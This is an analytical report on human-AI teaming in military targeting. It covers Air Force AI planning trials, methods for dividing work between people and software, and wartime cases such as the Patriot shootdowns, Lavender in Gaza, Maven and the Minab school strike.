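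The Air Force has published less about its 2026 trials. In May, a larger trial called MASH chained three tools together. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched a weapon to it, and the third built a plan around that choice. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking (an order to deal with one problem) a week earlier, and completed five or six with the tool (Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund said that early trends matched those in the previous trials but that analysis was still under way (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

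The U.S. Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Its software compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools and showed crews and developers the results as they worked. Henley's release, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

| Trial | People without the tool | Tool alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 16 minutes, 3 options | 8 seconds, 10 options | No score released |
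| DASH 3, September 2025 | 19 minutes, 48% viable | Best tool: under a minute, 97% viable | No score released |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking (one captain's account) | No score released | Five or six taskings (same captain) |
| DASH, July 2026 | No score released | No score released | No score released |

### What the figures compare

Air Force officers treat these results as evidence for teamwork. Colonel Jonathan Zall said that DASH 2 had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Ohlund argues that software can explore many more combinations of aircraft, timing and support than a crew can, which gives a commander alternatives when something goes wrong. Ohlund also says that people still make the final decision. Operators' comments partly support this argument. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at the start of DASH 3, called some of the AI's plans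 "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on. A sergeant in DASH 2 said he would automatically send a surveillance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do it without endangering a crew.

However, the headline figures compare the tool with people. To show that a crew and a tool together do better than either alone, the Air Force would need to score crews alone, the tool alone and crews using the tool on the same problems. It probably has some of these scores, because Henley's DASH 2 release describes a comparison of crews with and without AI. Taken at face value, the DASH 3 figures are a better argument for automating this step than for teaming, because the tool is right 97% of the time and people are right 48% of the time. The meta-analyses suggest that when a tool is so much more accurate than people, adding a person is likely to lower the score.

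Ohlund himself gave several good reasons not to take them at face value in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, and pressed them to answer quickly. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews worked on unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks, after reading about 20 pages of briefing material that they often misremembered. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. So the 48% is probably a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their normal work.

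The 97% probably overstates the software's ability too. The company behind the best tool had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use. People also simulated the weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The trial therefore didn't fully test whether the tools could handle weather, the example Claude gave of what they had missed in DASH 2.

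Reporting only the best of several tools inflates the figure further. Suppose all seven teams in DASH 3 had built equally good tools, each producing viable plans 85% of the time, and evaluators had scored 20 plans from each. Luck alone would raise the top tool's score to about 95% on average. A force can reasonably buy the best tool, but it should test that tool again on new problems before quoting a score for it. The release doesn't report the other tools' scores, how many plans were scored, who judged them or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

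The MASH figure comes closest to measuring how a human-AI team performs, but it is one officer's account in a press release. It measures quantity and gives little information about quality. Between the two measurements, his team also practised for a week while developers sat behind them and adjusted the tools in response to their feedback.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, each correctly 97% of the time, and nobody corrected its errors along the way, only about 67% of the finished plans would be error-free, assuming the errors were independent.

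### When overriding the system helps

A person who is less accurate than an AI tool can still improve on its results, but only if their overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and each case has two possible answers, so overriding a wrong answer always corrects it. One operator overrides 10 answers, 4 of which were wrong. She corrects 4 errors but introduces 6, so the number of correct answers falls to 93. Another operator overrides only 3 answers, all of them wrong, and the number rises to 98, even though he caught fewer of the tool's errors than she did.

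If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps when the tool is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Before the operator looks at anything else, the odds that the tool is right are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. To justify overriding the tool, the operator needs evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the tool is wrong as when it is right. The table gives this threshold for other levels of accuracy.

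| Tool's accuracy | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the tool is wrong |
|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 97% | 32 |

A vague sense that something looks odd might justify overriding a tool that is right 73% of the time, but it rarely justifies overriding one that is right 97% of the time. Operators need less evidence to override a tool when wrongly following it is worse than wrongly overriding it. If striking a wrong target is ten times as bad as refusing a right one, an operator can justify refusing a strike recommendation from a tool that is right 95% of the time with evidence that is 1.9 times as likely to appear if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right.

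The most reliable source of strong evidence against an AI's advice is information the system doesn't have. A battle manager who knows that cloud covers the target has an excellent reason to reject a recommended infrared weapon, even if the software is usually good. This advantage can disappear once engineers add a weather feed, and Claude expects later versions of the tools to account for such information. People will keep the advantage for longer when the information never enters a database, such as when a pilot mentions over the radio that the crew is exhausted.

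People's advantage in unusual cases is less certain. White (2026), in *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP*, warns that predictive tools are vulnerable to deception and fail to predict rare events. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* objects to the enthusiasm about DASH 3 on similar grounds, arguing that an enemy could use decoys and fake signals to make the software produce a polished plan from a false picture. But decoys fool people too, and the DASH 3 crews did badly because the problems were new to them. The software did well because the briefing material covered those problems. People are more likely to help when a case is entirely missing from the documents and data and they have seen something like it before.

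A person may also know what the commander wants when the system doesn't have that information. In *The Machine Staff*, "viable" means roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A viable plan can still risk an aircrew for a target that isn't worth it. An officer who rejects such a plan has done something useful, but a score based on viability would count the rejection as the loss of a good option.

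Judging a plan may be easier than drafting one, so planners whose own plans are viable only 48% of the time might still be good reviewers. Suppose a tool offers 10 options, 7 of them viable, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the viable ones and 20% of the rest. If the commander picks at random from the accepted options, the chance of a viable plan rises from 70% to 91%. The reviewer rejects some viable options, but this matters little when the commander needs only one. With a tool whose options are 97% viable, the same reviewer raises the chance only from 97% to about 99%.

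The reviewer needs time to check the AI's solutions. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. Checking one company's output at two minutes per solution would take more than 200 hours, so a crew would check only the top-ranked solutions and trust the software about the rest.

### Other reasons to keep a person

If a person has to decide anyway for legal, ethical or safety reasons, it matters less whether the team outperforms the better of the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases it makes sense to ask whether people do better with AI than without it, and on average they do.

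Keeping people involved in planning also provides a backup. *The Machine Staff* argues that any force preparing to fight a capable enemy should expect its data to get worse during the war, and that planners who have stopped working without software may be unable to do so when the network fails. If several people understand the plan, they can also cover for one another when a section chief is lost. These benefits would not show up in the scores of a two-week trial with working computers.

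War on the Rocks proposes shrinking headquarters mainly by cutting the jobs of people who produce information, while keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it. This fits the DASH results, in which software produced options fastest and experienced operators caught assumptions that made some of those options unworkable. But if software does all the planning, the next generation of officers may lack the experience to check it, a problem Bainbridge warned about in automated plants.

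## How do analysts work out who depends on whom?

A battle manager who knows that cloud covers a target can correct a software proposal that doesn't account for it, but only if the proposal arrives in time and shows which sensor the weapon uses. Designers therefore have to work out what information each person and system has and needs, and who is supposed to check whom. The oldest method splits the work into separate tasks and assigns each to whichever party does it better, but this works badly for augmented judgement because the tasks aren't separate.

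### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with machines in 11 statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Engineers also call the Fitts list the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

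If a force applied Fitts's list literally to targeting, software would search the hours of video and the operator would make the judgements. Some entries are out of date because software now perceives patterns too, but a force could simply update them. Fitts's team expected such changes and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that asking "who does what" fails because automation changes the nature of people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Updating the list of what humans and machines each do better would not answer this objection. When software takes over searching for a fuel depot, only the search has moved to the machine on paper, but the analyst who no longer does the search knows less about the town when judging the lorry at the gate.

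*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem with a simulated robot that had to pick up a hose under a distant operator's control. The robotics team first recorded a successful sequence of movements and had the robot replay it. The attempt often failed because the robot could not tell whether it had gripped the hose and the replay gave the operator no chance to look. The team then had the robot show each movement before making it, and let the operator change, repeat or skip it.

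Lawmakers can make the mistake in the other direction, by adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this habit the "MABA-MABA trap" in *Humans in the Loop*. For example, a reviewer who is added because a detector has no judgement still sees only what the detector passes on.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of why people automate things. It does well as such a theory, because organisations do mostly automate what machines do better. De Winter and Dodou also point out that many of the more detailed methods proposed since have a narrow scope and are supported only by laboratory evidence. Their defence is reasonable, but a theory that explains why armies hand video searches to software doesn't help a designer decide what the analyst should see afterwards.

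The list is also hard to apply to particular tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning recall that Fitts's team called for research to measure people and machines on the same tasks. Nearly 35 years later, they note, a reviewer found that allocation methods still assumed such data existed. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review that took a broader view, concluding that allocation is a matter of exploring trade-offs between several possible arrangements.

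### Four methods

The main alternatives start from different material, so they find different things.

| Method | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive task analysis | Interviews with experts and observation of their work | The cues, knowledge and likely errors behind each difficult decision |
| Cognitive work analysis | Doctrine, rules, equipment, procedures and interviews | A map of the constraints that anyone doing the work must respect |
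| Interdependence analysis | A breakdown of the task and a list of who can do what | Who performs and who supports each subtask, and what they must see and be able to change |
| System-theoretic process analysis | The losses to prevent and a diagram of who controls whom | Unsafe commands, the missing feedback that could cause them, and safety requirements |

*Cognitive task analysis* is a way to study how skilled people make hard decisions. An interviewer typically has an expert choose a difficult case from experience and put its events in order. The interviewer then asks, for each decision, what the expert noticed, what else seemed possible and what a beginner would have missed. Observing experts also helps, because people can't always describe what they do by habit and can misremember, like the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment who recalled cues that had never appeared. The method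 suits a force that wants to know what its best analysts look for before it automates part of their job, but it is less useful for a job that doesn't exist yet.

*Cognitive work analysis* starts with the purposes of the work, the functions that serve them and the equipment available. Analysts then ask which decisions come up in which situations, what strategies could handle them, who could carry out each strategy and what skills that person would need. The constraints they identify hold whichever software the force buys. In targeting, for example, satellite images might arrive six hours late, or only two people might have access to a certain database.

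*System-theoretic process analysis*, developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of civilians, and draw a diagram of every command and every piece of feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could result if someone gives it, if nobody gives it, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. They then look for causes, and often find that a person gave the wrong command because feedback was late or missing. For instance, an order to strike a building is unsafe if the building's use has changed and nothing on the commander's screen could show the change.

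*Interdependence analysis* is part of Johnson and colleagues' method, coactive design. They distinguish hard dependencies, in which one party can't do the task without another, from soft ones, in which help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is meeting a soft dependency. The analysis goes through these steps:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources each one requires.
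2. List the possible arrangements, with one party performing the subtask and others supporting.
3. Grade how well each party could perform or support it.
4. Pick the arrangements worth having and derive what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Choose the displays, controls and rules that meet those requirements.
6. Check how each choice affects everyone else.

*Observability* means that each party can see what it needs to know about the others, the task and the surroundings. *Predictability* means that each can anticipate the others well enough to plan around them. *Directability* means that each can influence what the others do, whether by an order or a warning. Johnson and colleagues want enough of each rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

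The last step matters because a remedy can create a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog to find the way, but then needs to be able to tell the dog where to go.

### One old database entry

Suppose a database lists a building as an army vehicle workshop, and someone last confirmed this 26 months ago. The army has since moved out and a bakery has moved in. Software nominates the building as a target on the strength of the entry. Recent images show vans at the loading doors, which fits a workshop as well as a bakery. (The case is invented and is not a reconstruction of the strike on the school in Minab.)

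The table follows the nomination through the targeting cycle. The last column is an addition to Johnson and colleagues' format. An analyst would fill it in by asking each party separately who checks whether the entry is still current.

| Subtask | Who performs it | Who can support or check it | What the supporter must see | Who is assumed to check the entry's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the entry | Data steward | Regional analyst | Which entries the software is using | Whoever uses the entry |
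| Nominate the building | Software | Imagery analyst | The entry and its date | Data steward, according to the software's designers |
| Match the building to the entry | Imagery analyst | Second analyst | The dates of the image and the entry | Data steward |
| Write the target file and estimate civilian harm | Targeteer | Regional analyst | Who uses the building now | Imagery analyst |
| Review the file | Legal adviser | Targeteer | The adviser's questions about the evidence | Targeteer |
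| Approve the strike | Commander | Legal adviser | Unresolved doubts and the oldest evidence in the file | Legal adviser |
| Confirm the target and fire | Crew | Imagery analyst | The crew's live picture of the building | Commander |

The last column, read from the bottom up, leads from the crew to the commander, the legal adviser, the targeteer, the imagery analyst and then the data steward. The steward assumes that whoever uses an entry will check its date, which leads back to the software and the imagery analyst. Everyone therefore expects someone else to check the entry's age, and nobody does.

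None of these people is being careless. The steward may look after 40,000 entries and can't tell which of them will matter tomorrow. The imagery analyst did check that the building at those coordinates matches the one in the file. A flow chart of the process would look reassuring, because it would show five people handling the nomination after the software made it. Someone can find the gap only by asking what each of them takes for granted.

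The obvious fix is to add a subtask, "establish whether the army still uses the building", and decide who should perform it. Johnson and colleagues grade the options by colour. For the performer, green means able to do it alone, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For the supporter, green means help that saves effort, yellow means help that improves reliability, orange means help the performer can't do without, and red means no help. The grades here are guesses that a real team would have to test.

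| What the subtask requires | Software performs | Analyst supports | Analyst performs | Software supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find when someone last confirmed the use | Green | Red | Yellow | Green |
| Notice changes since then | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Work out what the building is for now | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Ask someone who knows the town | Red | Orange | Green | Red |

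The software can't finish two of the subtask's four parts without the imagery analyst. She can do all four alone, although the software could save her a search for the date and flag changes she might overlook. The better arrangement is therefore to make her responsible for the subtask and have the software help.

The requirements follow from that choice. Everyone from the analyst to the commander must be able to see when someone last confirmed the building's use, which may not be when someone last edited the record. The software must hold back every nomination whose evidence is older than a fixed limit, say six months, and operators must know the limit, so that when no warning appears they know the evidence is within it. The analyst must be able to stop the nomination, request a new image and correct the entry.

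The new rule gives analysts more work. If the software makes 200 nominations a day and holds 60 of them, and the analyst needs 20 minutes to check each one on hold, the checks take 20 hours a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. A commander short of analysts may raise the rule's limit to two years. Targeteers may also start to treat any building that isn't on hold as verified, even though a bakery can replace a workshop in less than six months.

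The other methods would add to this. Cognitive task analysis might reveal that an experienced analyst tells a bakery from a workshop by what time the vans leave. System-theoretic process analysis covers feedback as well as commands, so it would show whether the steward ever hears that the analyst rejected the building. If not, the software will nominate the building again tomorrow, perhaps to a different analyst. The table of subtasks could easily leave out this problem because it traces the nomination in only one direction.

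### Designing for human control

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, combine several of these methods in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They want to make human control something engineers can design and test. What makes control meaningful is disputed. Their working answer is that people must make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. People must also have the time and information to make these decisions. A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made.

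In the analysis phase, designers examine the technology and its context, using tools such as cognitive work analysis. They write scenarios, including some in which things go wrong, and take them to soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to find where values conflict. In the bakery case, one conflict is over how many lawful targets the force will give up to avoid acting on old evidence.

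In the design phase, analysts choose from "team design patterns", which are reusable ways to divide morally sensitive work. In the pattern for decision support, a person and a machine perform the moral task together. In another, the person decides in advance and the machine applies the decision later. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control. A commander who exercises prior control by fixing the six-month limit before the operation has more time to think but knows less about the eventual circumstances, so they expect the best designs to combine prior and real-time control.

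In the evaluation phase, they propose three measures. The first is whether people feel in control. The second, "moral ability", is whether they had the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well. The third is whether, looking back, they find the team's behaviour ethically acceptable. Moral ability seems the most useful for targeting, because an evaluator can ask a commander during an exercise how old the evidence is and compare the answer with the file. A commander who approved the strike on the bakery could score well on the other two measures as long as he didn't know the building was a bakery.

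Van Diggelen and colleagues tried part of this approach with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where a building had exploded. Unarmed, dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims. Some soldiers said control was important but they didn't want to approve many of a robot's actions one by one. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The designers turned these comments into requirements to limit communication and show each robot's location and activity. At a workshop a week later, the soldiers discussed which values mattered in such a mission, and one said care should always come before speed.

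This was an early design study, and none of the patterns had been finally chosen, so it can't show whether they work. Its robots also moved around a town, whereas targeting software mostly affects what people see. Van Diggelen and colleagues' definition of keeping moral decisions with people rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of those decisions. But a detector that leaves a vehicle unmarked influences the outcome without anyone noticing. Read strictly, the definition would exclude much of the decision support that their own pattern allows.

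### Co-learning models

A table of dependencies describes one moment, but people and software change. For example, an analyst may learn that the database is poor for one district, and engineers may retrain an AI model on her corrections. Co-learning models are meant to represent this mutual adjustment.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate it with six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust in the AI, the AI's authority to act, and the person's mental workload. Each changes at a rate that depends on other conditions. For authority the rule is:

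rate of change of authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty

They apply the model to an invented plan for a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The attack could also cut off hospital data links. The k values are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority begins to rise at a rate of 0.18. For about half an hour of simulated planning, both parties learn and trust grows. Then trust collapses, and the AI's authority falls with it. The expected military advantage outweighs the expected civilian harm for only 44% of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, change or abandon the attack.

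Maathuis and Cools take this as evidence that the model is effective, partly because it behaves as one would expect from doctrine. But they built that behaviour into the model, and no people took part. They also say that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with the starting values for trust and awareness, their equation would let authority rise slightly even if uncertainty jumped to 1.

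The model is more useful as a list of questions that a fixed table leaves out. For instance, a designer can ask what happens to the operator's workload when trust falls and the software hands its tasks back. Learning may not help by itself. Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 experiment with people and a rescue robot in which structured co-learning improved people's understanding of their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

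### Evidence, cost and changing software

The best evidence for interdependence analysis comes from Johnson and colleagues' own entry in a robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Of the 26 teams that qualified, theirs came first with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up had 39. In the five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 recorded sequences of movements. Only half ran without the operator stepping in, and eight failed, but the team recovered every time. The operator used one easy control for 99% of arm commands, but without the clumsier backup the team had kept, it would have failed three of the five runs.

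These results support keeping more than one way to do a task, but they are weaker evidence for the method itself, because nobody compared the team with an equally skilled one that ran the same robot without the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. Their operator could see within moments that the robot had dropped the hose, whereas a targeteer may never learn that the supposed workshop was a bakery. Neither they nor van Diggelen and colleagues tested their methods in a targeting cell. A force that fills in the tables will probably find gaps, but it can't yet tell how many mistaken strikes that would prevent.

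All four methods need time from experienced people, whom a force at war can least spare. Suppose analysts interview 12 experts for two hours each and spend two days working through each interview. With eight-hour days, that takes 27 working days before they draw any tables. The time needed also depends on how far they take the analysis. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite research that divides decisions about force into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war, while the bakery table has seven rows. The analysis may save some work later. Johnson and colleagues decided from theirs not to build software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do that easily.

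When two analysts consult the same database, a table can list two checks where there is really only one, so it needs to record which evidence each person uses. Formal roles can also mislead, since a legal adviser may have the authority to send a file back but never do so because the last one who did got a reputation for being slow. An observer might notice this reluctance, which nobody would record in a table.

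Frequent software changes are probably the hardest problem. If each of the 50 or more companies behind Maven changed its part once per 90-day development cycle, the system would change about every two days. A retrained model can become worse at recognising bakeries while every box and arrow in the analysis stays the same, and a new interface can hide a date that used to be visible.

Repeating the whole analysis every two days is impossible. A force could instead list the assumptions behind each row, such as "the software displays the date of the last confirmation", and name a person responsible for each assumption. When a component changed, the people responsible would recheck only the assumptions that involved it. This would catch a missing date, but it could miss a change in operators' behavior, such as targeteers gradually no longer looking at a date that has been fine for months.

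## What happened when such systems were used in war?

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are still the best-documented failures of this kind. They killed British and American aircrew, and both governments investigated. Accounts of the later cases in Gaza, Somalia, Syria and Iran rely much more on anonymous officials.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought the rules should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

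The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed without the aircrew knowing. A second, simpler set of codes might have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct line to headquarters. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

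The board judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, trust the system, and recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. Knowing more about the wider war would also have helped, because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft and Iraq's air force wasn't flying.

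On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time Patriot had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes that officers saw the supposed missile and ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in auto-fire mode and launched at once, although nobody had meant to order a shot. In the Tornado case, a person had decided to fire, so the same weakness in classification led to deaths both when Patriot served as decision support and when it served as an autonomous weapon.

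The US Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, to explain what had gone wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), his main account, he blames designers who automated most of an engagement without working out what the crew would need to know, and an army culture of trusting the system without question. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the army did not fully fix the problem or teach crews to expect it. It trained them mostly through drills, which made them fast but gave them little practice in questioning what the screen showed.

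The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions in 2005 and recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. The crew in Kuwait took the lack of an identification signal from the Tornado as evidence that it was an enemy, although the army had good reason to know that this was weak evidence.

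### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel, one of the two systems at the centre of the reporting from Gaza. In November 2023, it described Gospel as a tool that extracts intelligence quickly and recommends targets to a human analyst. These targets are buildings and other structures. The other system, Lavender, reportedly marks people, but the military disputes that description.

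Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, by comparing their data with that of known members. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. It sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, members' relatives, or people whose phone had once belonged to a member, because their communication patterns resembled members'.

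According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90% were right. The army then let officers rely on the list alone when attacking junior suspects. One officer, who called himself "a stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups do not have women in their ranks.

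At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list, 3,700 of the names would be wrong. That number is only an illustration, because the list changed with the cut-off score the army chose, and the army did not attack everyone on it. Among people Lavender had marked by mistake, the check would catch a woman but almost never a policeman.

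The officers could have looked at the intelligence behind a score, but they said the army didn't require them to. If this is true, automation bias doesn't explain the 20 seconds well, because commanders had decided in advance how little checking was enough. Their account also would not really conflict with the experiments in which Shereshevsky and colleagues found Israeli personnel wary of AI recommendations, because the participants in those experiments were free to act on their doubts.

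Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 for a strike on a junior suspect in the first weeks. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Strikes under that rule would have killed a great many civilians even if the target list had contained no errors.

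The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that being in the database did not make a person a lawful target, and that analysts must examine each target independently. *The Guardian* then reported on a February 2023 talk in which a colonel from Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that looks for people who resemble known members of a group. The talk strongly suggests that such a tool existed, though the colonel said that people made the decisions.

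The evidence for these claims is uneven. There is good evidence that software ranked people, and there is a second source for the casualty limits. The 20-second and 90% figures rely on what a few unnamed officers told one journalist, and nobody outside the military has seen the logs needed to check them. There is also no published figure for how often Israeli analysts were wrong about suspects before they had Lavender.

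### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Maven's early record is even harder to judge, because the United States still classifies how many strikes the system's algorithms contributed to. One case became public in 2026, through Manson's history of the programme. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, according to Shabibi's investigation for Airwars. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

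The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Helicopter fire killed two of them and took off the right arm of the third, named Barakat. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle in this case, but people drew the wrong conclusion about who was in it. A better detector wouldn't have prevented that mistake and might make such mistakes more common, by showing commanders more vehicles about which they know nothing else. The public record doesn't include what the commander could have found out in the time available.

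For a broader picture, Shabibi examined Somalia, where Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Engineers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. The investigation, a version of which appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), found that civilian deaths rose when the military began using AI. It found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that the system made targeting more accurate and reduced harm.

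That is a fair challenge to the advocates, who have to support their claim. It is much weaker as evidence that Maven caused deaths, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes there in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, that increase would have raised deaths by 80%.

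Analysts in Somalia also stopped using the flickering first algorithms for a time, so deaths in the first months may have had little to do with the software. The number of civilian deaths is disputed, with Africa Command acknowledging far fewer than monitoring groups have reported. A real test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could make that comparison while the list of assisted strikes is secret.

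### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab. Teachers had been phoning parents to fetch their children because bombs were already falling on Tehran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, while Iranian state media have reported as many as 182.

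The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images examined for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show a wall separating the two since 2015, separate entrances for the school by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

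#### A remark in the wrong system

The US Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. The entry still described the site as military.

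An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool was not linked to the targeting database, so the remark never reached the people who used that database to choose targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

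In the invented bakery case, everyone assumed that somebody else had checked the age of the entry. In Minab, someone had done the difficult part and recognised that the building had changed, but there was no way to get that information into the target file. A commander who opened the file in February 2026 could not have found the remark there, although a recent satellite image or a web search could have raised the same doubt.

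The military also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The office had been updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

#### What Maven did, and what people thought it did

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation, based on unnamed officials involved in it. They say the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The Post's sources say Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and provided coordinates. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due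 to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report from March, says Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information. Both accounts of the coordinates could be true if Central Command's staff used Maven to create them.

Maven seems to have combined and ranked information that was already wrong. None of these accounts claims that a model labelled a picture of the school as a naval base. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but before this attack they did much of that work in several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

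Some people at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear where they got this expectation. The officials said they had relied on its AI too much. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

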